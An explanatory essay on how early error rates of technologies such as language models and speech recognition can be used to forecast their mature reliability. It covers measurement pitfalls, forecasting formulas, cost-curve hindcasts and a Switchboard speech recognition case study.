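# Early error rates and the mature reliability of information technologies

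## The question and the terms it needs

The error rate of an information technology is the share of its outputs that a judge marks as wrong, such as an incorrect word from a dictation program or a useless page that a search engine puts first. The rate is often high when a technology is new, and people who encounter it then use the mistakes they see to forecast how reliable it will become. These forecasts matter because people decide early whether to adopt a technology, restrict it or wait. The current case is the language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its false statements, usually made in fluent and confident prose, are called hallucinations.

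Forecasters can make the mistake of treating early errors as permanent. Republic World (2025), an Indian news site, described factual hallucinations as "baked into the process". They can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that somebody will fix the errors. Big Think repeats a rule from Ethan Mollick, who writes about working with AI: "Assume this is the worst AI you'll ever use." The rule is sound advice for retrying a tool that failed last year, but as a forecast it leaves out how far and how soon errors will fall, and whether every kind will. A better forecast requires knowing what produces the errors and what, if anything, removes them.

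Four older technologies have records long enough to test such forecasts. Speech recognition turns recorded speech into text. Machine translation turns text in one language into text in another. Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit, and volunteers find and correct its errors. Web search ranks pages in response to a query, and some site owners build pages purely to rank well.

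A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives a high probability to whatever comes next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compares the result of this stage to autocomplete. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and, ideally, does not state falsehoods with confidence. To answer a question, the program computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next.

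### Errors out of what?

An error rate is the number of errors divided by a total, called the denominator, which matters as much as the count of errors. If a program gives a ten-sentence answer with one wrong sentence, the error rate is 10% per sentence and 100% per answer. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first could think the program far more reliable than a reader who sees only the second.

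OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document about the testing of that model, reports both kinds of rate. OpenAI ran four models on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, and a separate grading model with web access looked for false claims in the answers. The chart OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these results:

| Model | Claims with a minor or major error | Answers with at least one major error |
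| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| gpt-5-main, its successor | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking, its successor | 4.5% | 4.8% |

The step from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main cut the error rate by 26% per claim and by 44% per answer. So the choice of measure changes the apparent speed of progress as well as the level. (The numerator differs too, since the per-answer rate leaves out minor errors.)

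An error rate per claim cannot be simply converted into an error rate per answer, because errors cluster. If errors were independent, an answer with *n* claims, each wrong with probability *p*, would contain at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found errors in 31.4% of 800 answers from 400 real dialogues. With two answers per dialogue, independence would put errors in about 53% of the dialogues, but the actual share was 40.8% because bad answers tended to occur in the same conversations. The clustering also varies between systems. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small test with 40 answers to questions about documents, a faulty answer from Google's Gemini contained four hallucinations on average and one from ChatGPT contained 1.5, so no single conversion factor would have worked for both.

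A percentage is nearly useless without its denominator. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% for this type of task alone.

### Frequency and severity

How often a technology errs is separate from how much harm each error does. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review article, describes a study by Asgari and colleagues of clinical notes that language models had written. According to the review, 1.47% of 12,999 sentences contained hallucinations, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

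Counting wrong sentences also misses whatever an answer leaves out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate the possible actions in 100 real medical consultations, then checked which actions AI systems recommended. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a necessary test the system never mentioned.

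Engineers often multiply the probability of a failure by its average severity. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply this to AI agents, which are language models that act on other software, for instance by changing files. They weight each violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity. An agent that commits minor violations in 8% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.02, as one that commits grave violations in 2% of tasks, though few users would be indifferent between them. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall average because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic, so the concern is practical.

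Older measures mostly ignore severity. The usual measure for speech recognition divides the number of errors by the number of words spoken, so omitting "not" counts the same as omitting "the".

### Closed-book questions and abstentions

A closed-book question is a factual question that a language model must answer without searching or using documents, so it tests the model's own store of facts. A response can be right, wrong, or an abstention, in which the model states that it does not know.

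Abstentions can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate*, which shares its title with the paper, compares two small models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Among the questions each model tried to answer, the error rates were 76% and 54%, respectively. Some sources add abstentions to wrong answers and call the total the hallucination rate.

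The grading also affects how models behave. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess has some chance of earning the point, so a model scores higher on average if it always guesses when it is unsure.

### Tests and ordinary use

SimpleQA is a test set, a fixed collection of inputs with reference answers. Because the inputs stay the same, a lower error rate next year reflects a change in the technology. But the questions in a test set are rarely a representative sample of what people ask.

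Test conversations are often harder than ordinary ones. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested its model on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. It warns that error rates on these conversations should be far higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to estimate ordinary rates before a release. OpenAI takes past conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and grades the result. It checked this method by replaying an old model whose real rates it knew. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for a group of misbehaviours that includes fabricating facts. The method can therefore distinguish a rate of 1% from 5%, but not from 1.2%.

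A test can also overstate how reliable a technology is by leaving out the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) and, separately, to 1,298 people in Britain, most of whom had one of these models to help them. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, and a control group without the models did better. Much of the loss occurred in the conversation. People left out symptoms, and the models then mentioned a relevant condition only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. When a model did mention one, people often left it out of their final answer. These models are now old and the figures may not hold for current ones, but a test of any model alone would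 miss this kind of failure.

An error rate is easier to interpret next to a human baseline, which is the error rate of people doing the same task under stated conditions. The baseline depends heavily on those conditions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that are easy for people but that at least one language model had answered incorrectly. People then answered them with pen and paper, without calculators or web search. They erred 19.7% of the time on the 315 candidate questions and 9.2% of the time on the 136 kept for the final test, in large part because the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three in four people solved. Many tests have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of image understanding and found a human baseline in only 49. Only one report gave the time limit for its human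 participants.

### Average reliability and consistency

Consistency is the degree to which a system gives the same result when it repeats the same task. Systems with the same average accuracy can differ in consistency. Suppose two programs each get 90% of tasks right, but the first always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, while the second fails on any given task one time in ten. Users can learn to avoid the tasks the first program fails on, but the second may fail on any task. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of tries that succeed, and average this over all tasks. The first program gets the maximum score of 1 and the second gets 0.64.

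*Humanity's First Exam* uses a stricter measure, which is whether a model is right every time. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four near-identical versions and estimated how often a model would be right on all sixteen tries, four at each version. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they were right on all sixteen for an average of 85.8% of the families.

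The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, erred on 2.2% of single tries and got 92.4% of the families entirely right. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got only about 70% of the families entirely right. Its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. For someone who relies on a program hundreds of times a day, whether errors are concentrated or scattered can matter more than another percentage point of average accuracy.

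### Floor, plateau and mature reliability

A floor is the level below which an error rate cannot fall with a given method or a given answer key. The answer key is the easier case to see. If 3% of the reference answers in a test set are wrong, a perfect system will show an error rate of about 3%. Graders set similar limits. When OpenAI had people check the grading model behind its GPT-5 figures, OpenAI found that they agreed with it on only 75% of claims, although a closer look at the disagreements tended to favour the grader. (Kelly and colleagues use "reliability floor" in another sense, for a model's performance when it must succeed every time, which they want developers to raise.)

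A plateau is a period of years in which the measured error rate hardly changes. Rabanser and colleagues use the word this way for a reliability score when they describe small gains across the industry over 24 months of new models. A plateau may mean that the technology has reached its lowest possible error rate, that the test can't detect further improvement, or that nobody has yet found the next method.

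It is easy to mistake the limits of a test for those of a technology. GPT-5 scored 57.7 on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, according to OpenAI, and GPT-6 Astra, which came out about a year later, scored 58.3. Between the same two models, the score on HealthBench Professional, a newer test with tasks for clinicians, rose from 46.2 to 64.7. OpenAI believes that the older test is approaching a "noise ceiling", a level above which differences in score no longer reflect differences in quality. A ceiling on scores is also a floor on errors, and anyone who looked only at the older test would have concluded that progress had stopped.

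Mature reliability is a technology's error rate in ordinary use once the technology is widely adopted and the rate changes little from year to year. The early forecasts are about this rate, even if the forecasters describe it differently. It need not be close to zero, and it can still change. A new method can lower it after years of little change, and a change in what people use the technology for can raise it.

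The four older technologies fail in different ways. A speech recogniser mishears a word, a translation program gets a sentence wrong, an encyclopedia article contains a false statement, and a search engine returns an unhelpful or misleading result. These errors have no common unit, so a lower error rate would not show that Wikipedia is more reliable than speech recognition. The trends are still comparable, because any of the error rates can fall steadily, stall, drop after a change of method or go back up. But comparing trends works only if each technology's denominator and test difficulty stay the same over the years. If researchers switch to a harder test halfway through, the error rate will jump although the technology has not got worse, and a curve fitted through the jump will give a bad forecast.

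## How a forecast is made from early error rates

To forecast an error rate, a forecaster takes the error rates measured so far, chooses a formula that fits them closely, and calculates its value for a later year. Formulas that fit the early measurements about equally well can give very different mature rates. Each formula also rests on an assumption about why errors are falling, and the forecast fails if that assumption is wrong.

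### Decline by a constant proportion

The simplest assumption is that a technology's error rate falls by the same proportion every year. A rate that starts at 40% and falls by a quarter each year is 30% after one year and 22.5% after two, so the yearly drop shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.5.

Some errors may be out of reach of the current method, so the fuller version of the formula includes a floor:

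*E*(*t*) = *F* + (*E*<sub>0</sub> − *F*)*r*<sup>*t*</sup>

Here *E*<sub>0</sub> is the error rate at the start, *F* is the floor, *t* is the number of years since the start, and *r* is the share of the removable errors that remains after each year. In the example, *r* is 0.75 and *F* is zero. Anyone who uses this formula assumes that improvement continues at a steady pace and that the floor does not change.

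### Decline with experience or data

Time does not remove errors by itself. A power law instead ties the error rate to something that might remove them:

*E* = *F* + *ax*<sup>−*b*</sup>

*x* could be the hours of recorded speech used to train a speech recogniser, or the number of units a factory has made. The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the formula to past readings. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the removable errors by 2<sup>−*b*</sup>. If *b* is 0.3, a doubling removes 19% of them, and removing half requires *x* to grow about tenfold.

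This pattern is best known from costs. Theodore Wright described it for aircraft in 1936, and Wright's law now means that the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launches, finds that the cost per kilogram fell by 0.34% for each 1% increase in the total payload sent to space, or about 21% for each doubling.

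If *x* grows by a constant percentage each year, the power law gives the same curve as constant proportional decline. If that percentage falls, the power law predicts a slower decline in errors. Suppose that *b* is 0.3, the floor is zero, and the error rate starts at 40%. If the data double every year, the error rate is 5% after ten years. If the data instead grow by the starting amount each year, they reach eleven times that amount after ten years, and the error rate is 19.5%. A forecaster who uses a power law therefore has to forecast the supply of data too.

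The choice of model can change a forecast noticeably. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if its cost keeps falling at a constant yearly rate. If the cost instead depends on how much solar power the world has installed, and installation slows as it eventually must, they forecast $12 to $15.

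### Finding and fixing faults

Reliability growth models describe a product that engineers test, repair and test again. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of their use by the US Department of Defense, traces them to observations of aircraft parts that Duane published in 1964. Duane found that the average failure rate so far falls as a power law of the total testing time *T*:

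*N*(*T*)/*T* = *kT*<sup>−*α*</sup>

*N*(*T*) is the number of failures up to time *T*, *k* is a constant, and *α* is the growth rate of reliability. According to *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, a NASA document, *α* usually lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Within that range, testing for ten times as long lowers the average failure rate by 37% to 75%.

Crow gave this curve a basis in probability theory in 1974. In Crow's model, failures occur at random at a rate of *μβT*<sup>*β*−1</sup>, where *μ* sets the scale and reliability improves if *β* is below 1. The model matches Duane's curve when *β* = 1 − *α*, but it also lets engineers calculate margins of error. It also gives the current failure rate, which is lower than the average so far because the average includes all the early failures. If *α* is 0.4, the current rate is 60% of the average.

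Progress slows in these models because common faults show up first. Fixing them improves reliability a lot, and the rare faults that remain take much longer to find.

The models assume that only the fixes change between tests. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that is tested in the cold, repaired, and then tested in the heat, where its failure rate may rise even though it has fewer faults. New functions can also raise the failure rate, because they bring new faults. The formula sets no lower limit on the failure rate, so the predicted rate keeps falling as long as testing continues, whereas *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling* points out that growth usually stops at some point. The Council's panel did not support using these models for long-range forecasts without thorough validation, and it expected validation to show that they fail to predict reliability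 "past the very near future".

Information technologies fit this picture to different degrees. Correcting a wrong date in an encyclopedia is much like replacing a faulty part. Retraining a language model changes many of its answers at once and can add errors as well as remove them. In web search, people who build pages to game the ranking keep creating new faults.

### How half a point changes a forecast

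The formula with a floor has three unknowns, so three yearly readings are just enough to solve it exactly:

*r* = (*E*<sub>1</sub> − *E*<sub>2</sub>) / (*E*<sub>0</sub> − *E*<sub>1</sub>)

*F* = (*E*<sub>0</sub>*E*<sub>2</sub> − *E*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>) / (*E*<sub>0</sub> + *E*<sub>2</sub> − 2*E*<sub>1</sub>)

Yearly readings of 40%, 30% and 22.5% give *r* = 0.75 and a floor of zero. The forecast for ten years after the last reading is 40 × 0.75<sup>12</sup>, or about 1.3%. If the last reading is half a point higher, at 23%, *r* is 0.7, the floor is about 6.7%, and the forecast is about 7.1%, more than five times as high.

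This happens because the formula for *F* divides by the difference between the two yearly drops. That difference is only 2.5 points in one case and 3 in the other, so a small error in a reading produces a large error in the floor. A last reading of 22%, for example, would give a floor of −10%, which is impossible.

More readings help, especially once the curve has begun to flatten, but by then the forecast is less useful. Energy forecasters have the same difficulty with S-curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off. Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024) examined several S-curve forecasts in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*. One from 2017 projected that wind and solar capacity would level off at about 1.8 terawatts in 2030, but the world had already installed 2.4 terawatts by 2023.

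A fitted floor also applies only to the method that produced the readings. *The real cost of sequencing* describes decades of roughly exponential growth in transistors per chip and hard drive capacity as a stack of S-curves, one for each new technique. Each technique improves quickly and then levels off, and the trend continues only because another technique takes over. Early readings cannot show whether a successor will arrive. Error rates on Switchboard, a test set of recorded telephone calls, can be used to check how much this matters for speech recognition.

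### Sampling error and faulty answer keys

Half a percentage point is less than the margin of error in most test results. If a system gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions wrong, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a system that is wrong on 10% of 1,000 questions, the margin is about 1.9 points either way.

At an error rate of 22.5%, the margin on 1,000 questions is 2.6 points, so the last reading in the example could easily have been anywhere from 19.9% to 25.1%. Even if the other two readings are exact, 25.1% gives a floor of about 20%, while 19.9% gives a decline that speeds up every year and has no floor. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 27,000 questions, or more when errors cluster, as they do within conversations. Reusing the same questions every year helps somewhat, because an unusually hard set then raises every reading and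 distorts the trend less than the level.

Extra questions do nothing about a faulty answer key. If a share *k* of the reference answers is wrong, and the system never happens to make the same mistakes as the key, then a true error rate of *e* shows up as

*k* + (1 − *k*)*e*

If 3% of the answer key is wrong, a fall in the true error rate from 1% to 0.5% is measured as a fall from 4.0% to 3.5%. The system has halved its errors, but the measured rate has dropped by only an eighth. A curve fitted to these measurements may fit very well, but it will level off at 3% because of the errors in the key. The only way to detect this is to recheck the key's answers.

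### Hindcasts of technology costs

A hindcast is a forecast made with only the data available at some past date and then compared with what happened. The largest collections of technology hindcasts are about costs.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues gathered yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted six formulas to the data before a given year, forecast the later costs, and repeated this for different starting years. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, followed closely by a constant yearly percentage decline, which they call Moore's law. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 a year, so forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty.

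These figures come from 37,745 forecast errors of five of the formulas. The researchers had dropped the sixth, which combined Wright's law with a yearly trend. It fitted the past well but forecast badly, a sign of overfitting, in which a formula is flexible enough to follow chance variation in the data. A floor adds another number to fit, so it also risks overfitting.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecast the costs of 53 technologies from only six years of data at a time. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. In their model, a technology's cost falls by a certain average percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock whose effect is permanent. The expected squared error of a forecast, on a logarithmic scale, is then

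*K*<sup>2</sup>(*τ* + *τ*<sup>2</sup>/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a shock, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes. The term *τ* comes from future shocks, and *τ*<sup>2</sup>/*m* comes from misjudging the trend. For a forecast ten years ahead, five past changes give 10 + 20 = 30 and twenty past changes give 10 + 5 = 15. Four times as much history therefore only halves the expected squared error.

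The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula gives, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for these runs and chose its size to match the errors. The corrected formula worked well up to 20 years ahead, though beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

Such tests favor Wright's law because they supply the actual later production, which no real forecaster would know. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested the law this way on 51 products. It still performed about as well as a constant yearly decline, because production of most products grew at a steady rate. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain too few exceptions to this pattern to tell the two laws apart. The three studies also share authors and much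 of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

Assumed floors have been too high, at least for solar power. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, found that many energy models included a minimum cost for solar systems and that actual costs repeatedly fell below it. They also examined 2,905 projections of how fast those costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade instead of the projected 23%.

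A floor is more credible if it comes from a part of the total that has stopped improving. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power into the turbine and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs have not fallen in almost three decades. They therefore estimate a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. The forecast could still be wrong if those other costs begin to fall.

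A forecaster can split an error rate into parts and forecast each one separately. Suppose a system has an error rate of 10%, of which 8 percentage points are falling by a quarter each year and 2 have not changed. The total falls to 8% in the first year, and extrapolating that 20% decline gives 1.1% after ten years. Forecasting the two parts separately gives 2.5%.

### Why costs are an imperfect guide

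According to Farmer and Lafond, the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. If an error rate of 40% fell by the same factor, it would reach 0.017%, and a test with 1,000 questions would most likely record no errors. Long before the rate fell that low, mistakes in the answer key would hide any further progress. Cost data contain errors too, but nothing quite like a flawed answer key, which sets a minimum on the error rate a test can measure.

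Forecasting is also harder when the unit of measurement changes over time. A kilowatt-hour today is the same amount of electricity as in 1980, but Farmer and Lafond admit that some of their other units are less stable. A television set, for example, is now a much better product. Units for error rates are usually unstable, because researchers replace a test when systems get too good at it, and users give a better system harder tasks. The organisers of machine translation contests choose new texts each year, so a forecaster who uses their results has to correct for difficulty.

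Published error rates are also often records, the best results anyone has achieved on a test so far. A record can't get worse, even when the error rate in ordinary use rises, for instance because people find new ways to exploit a system or a company switches to a cheaper one.

The cost studies are therefore good evidence that trends often persist, that uncertainty grows quickly with time, and that simple formulas tend to forecast better than flexible ones. The studies do not show whether error rates fall, or how fast.

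### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil and nuclear power, whose costs had risen. Removing them was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide. A forecaster with six years of data would not have known which technologies to leave out.

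Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Even among technologies that improve, rates vary widely. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistors became about 39% cheaper per year and milk about 2%. *Metric selection bias* warns against taking Moore's law as typical, since people remember it because it was exceptional.

Speech recognition, machine translation, Wikipedia and web search all survived, and billions of people now use them. Imagine ten new technologies that all start with an error rate of 40%. Four improve to 5% and become popular, while the other six stay at 40% and disappear. Someone who later studies only the popular ones will find that error rates always fell by seven-eighths, even though each technology had only a four in ten chance of improving that much. Few long series of measurements exist for technologies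 that failed because they made too many errors, so it is hard to correct this bias with more data.

The four cases are more useful for the narrower question of how well early error rates would have predicted later ones in technologies that became widespread. Survivorship bias matters less here, because even successful technologies can stall for years or get worse in some respects, but it still makes forecasts of falling error rates look more accurate than they are.

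### Three simple forecasts

Because a fitted floor is so unstable, a fair test of early error rates should use forecasts that fit few or no parameters. Three such forecasts are worth trying on each historical case that has the necessary data.

- **No change.** The error rate stays at its latest value. This is what people assume when they treat early errors as permanent.
- **Constant proportional decline.** The error rate keeps falling by its average yearly percentage so far, with a floor of zero. This is the assumption that somebody will fix the errors, with a speed attached.
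- **Decline to the human baseline.** The gap between the technology and people doing the same task shrinks by its average yearly percentage so far. The human baseline takes the place of *F*, so there is no floor to fit.

The table applies them to the example above, with an assumed human baseline of 5%, and adds the fitted floor for comparison. All forecasts are for ten years after the last reading.

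| Forecast | Last reading 22.5% | Last reading 23% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 22.5% | 23.0% |
| Constant proportional decline | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Decline to the human baseline | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Decline to a fitted floor | 1.3% | 7.1% |

The half point hardly changes the simple forecasts. They still differ widely, so comparing them with what happened can distinguish between them even if the measurements are rough.

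The human baseline is a convenient reference point, but there is no general reason for a machine's error rate to stop there. It may level off well above the baseline or fall below it, and once it is below, this forecast no longer makes sense. The baseline also has to come from the same test as the other readings and, in a proper hindcast, from the same period or earlier. With only one early reading, a forecaster can make only one of the three forecasts, that the error rate will not change.

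Which forecast is more accurate can depend on whether one measures the miss in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose that the last reading was 22.5% and the error rate ten years later turns out to be 6%. A forecast of constant proportional decline misses by 4.7 percentage points and a forecast of no change misses by 16.5, so the decline forecast is much closer. But the decline forecast was too low by a factor of 4.7 and the no-change forecast was too high by a factor of 3.8, so by ratio no change is closer. Percentage points are better for someone who wants to know how many more errors to expect than the forecast implied. Ratios are better for judging whether a forecaster understood the pace of progress, which is why the cost studies use them.

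## Speech recognition: fast gains, a plateau, then a new method

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have tested speech recognisers on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. The best published error rate fell from 43% in 1995 to 4.3% in 2021. Most of that fall came in two bursts, and between them the rate changed so little that some observers thought the technology had reached its limit.

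These figures are word error rates. To calculate one, a scoring program lines up the transcript with a reference transcript and counts the words that the recogniser replaced (*S*), left out (*D*) or added (*I*). It then divides by the number of words spoken (*N*):

Word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

If someone says "the meeting is not on Tuesday morning" and the recogniser writes "the meeting is on Tuesday in mourning", it has left out "not", added "in" and replaced "morning". Three errors in seven spoken words is an error rate of 43%, about the level of 1995. Added words count as errors but not as spoken words, so a very bad transcript can have an error rate above 100%.

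### How the older recognisers worked

By 2010, nearly all recognisers had used the same design, the hidden Markov model, for about two decades. Wegmann and Gillick (2010), in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, describe how it works:

1. The program cuts the recording into frames, one for every hundredth of a second, and describes the sound of each frame with a few dozen numbers.
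2. A pronouncing dictionary turns each candidate word into a chain of speech sounds. The program splits each sound into about three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end.
3. For each state, a formula gives the probability of any particular frame. The formula is usually a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves that engineers fit to transcribed recordings.
4. A language model gives the probability of the words themselves, using counts of how often short sequences of words occur in text.
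5. The program searches for the words *w* that give the highest value of *P*(*x* | *w*) × *P*(*w*)<sup>*κ*</sup>, where *x* is the series of frames and *κ* sets how much the language model counts.

The program calculates the probability of a whole recording by multiplying the probabilities of its frames. This is correct only if the frames are independent once the states are known, and in real speech they are not. A long vowel produces many similar frames, and the program treats each one as independent evidence.

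Wegmann and Gillick, who worked at the speech company Nuance, measured how many errors came from the false assumption that frames are independent. A deliberately simple recogniser had an error rate of 18% on recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. When they replaced every frame with a random frame from the same state, which made the frames independent, the error rate fell to 0.5%, so the false assumption had caused most of the errors. Larger models brought the rate on the real recordings below 6%, but Wegmann and Gillick believed that a single recogniser of this type could not go much lower.

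Engineers had mostly relied on more training data, and the returns were shrinking. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked at published results for news broadcasts, including one series in which the error rate fell from 26.4% with 8 hours of training speech to 21.0% with 140 hours, or about 1.3 percentage points per doubling. Extrapolating from such trends, Moore estimated that an error rate near zero would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours of speech, the equivalent of 4 to 70 human lifetimes of listening. The estimates depend on the formula used, since a straight line reaches zero and a power law never does. Moore concluded that more data alone would not be enough and that the field needed a method that learned more from each hour.

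### "Rest in Peas"

Robert Fortner took the argument further in a May 2010 blog post, *Rest in Peas*. He wrote that accuracy had topped out at 80% in 2001, well short of the 98% that people could reach, and that more data and computing power had made no difference. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had moved its money elsewhere, and the US standards institute NIST had stopped testing recognisers on conversations.

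Fortner's explanation was that a recogniser favours probable words, so it tends to replace a rare word with a common one that sounds similar, and the rare words often carry the meaning. In Fortner's view, no collection of text could fix this, because there are too many possible sentences. Computers would first have to understand language, and nobody knew how to make them do that. Fortner concluded that the "approach of the last two decades has hit a dead end."

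The post spread widely, and the programming blog Coding Horror repeated its argument in *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, but others disagreed. EconLog (2010) published a reader's report of a reply by Jeff Foley, who argued that recognisers were still improving. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* pointed out that Fortner had mostly described stagnant research rather than a dead technology. The fullest reply was *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, in Speech Technology, by Roberto Pieraccini, an executive at the speech company SpeechCycle. He wrote that an accuracy figure means nothing without a context, and that recognisers tuned for narrow tasks got more than 90% of words right. He also expected that "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would eventually find a better method.

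Fortner's figure of 80% accuracy was out of date, since Wegmann and Gillick put the error rate on conversations at around 15% in the same year. But they agreed that the gains had slowed and might have ended. Fortner was right that the method had reached its limit, but he wrongly treated that as the limit of the technology. Wegmann and Gillick had better grounds for hope than most of the people who replied to Fortner, because they had found a specific fault that a better model could fix.

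### What neural networks replaced

The new method arrived within about a year. A deep neural network passes numbers through many layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between the layers. In 2011 Seide and colleagues showed that such networks made far fewer errors on Switchboard than Gaussian mixtures. At first the networks replaced only the Gaussian mixtures, while the states, dictionary and search stayed the same.

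*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) suggests one reason why neural networks did better than Gaussian mixtures. Each Gaussian mixture needs enough recordings of its own state to be accurate, and IBM had seen no benefit from more than about 10,000 states with them. The states in a neural network share most of the calculations, so recordings of one sound can help the network recognize another, and IBM could use 32,000 states.

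Later networks could also use a longer stretch of sound around each frame, which probably reduced the harm from the independence assumption. Networks then took over part of the language modelling. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system in which neural language models removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. By 2021 the best systems used networks that turn sound directly into text (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021, *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*).

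In 2015, Saon and colleagues at IBM extrapolated from past trends and expected machines to match people on Switchboard within a decade, which they took to mean an error rate of about 4%. Their timing was good, since Tüske and colleagues reached 4.3% in 2021. But Saon's team had also expected to need several orders of magnitude more training data. The 2021 system learned from about 2,000 hours of speech, as the 2015 one had, and a version trained on only 300 hours reached 5.0%.

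### The Switchboard record

The table gives the main results. CallHome is a companion test with calls between friends and relatives, who speak more casually.

| Year | Developer | Switchboard | CallHome | Test recordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | IBM | 43% | | An earlier Switchboard test |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% | | 2000 test set |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% | | 2004 test set |
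| Early 2010s | Several groups | 12–14% | 19–26% | 2000 test set |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 14.1% | 2000 test set |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 11.0% | 2000 test set |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 10.3% | 2000 test set |
| 2021 | IBM | 4.3% | 6.8% | 2000 test set |

Error rates depend heavily on the recordings used for testing. Tüske and colleagues ran their best system on several sets of telephone conversations, and its error rate ranged from 4.3% to 9.0%. The error rates for 1995 and 2004 come from different recordings than the others, so the comparison is only rough. The others all come from the same 2.1 hours of speech, with 40 speakers and about 21,400 words.

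### The hindcast

Suppose that a forecaster in 2000 knew the readings for 1995 and 2000 and the human baseline of 4% that Lippmann (1997) had published. Between the two readings the error rate fell by an average of 14.8% a year. The three simple forecasts then give these results:

| Forecast made in 2000 | For 2010 | For 2015 | For 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 19.3% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
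| Constant proportional decline | 3.9% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Decline to the human baseline | 6.4% | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Measured | about 15% | 8.0% | 4.3% |

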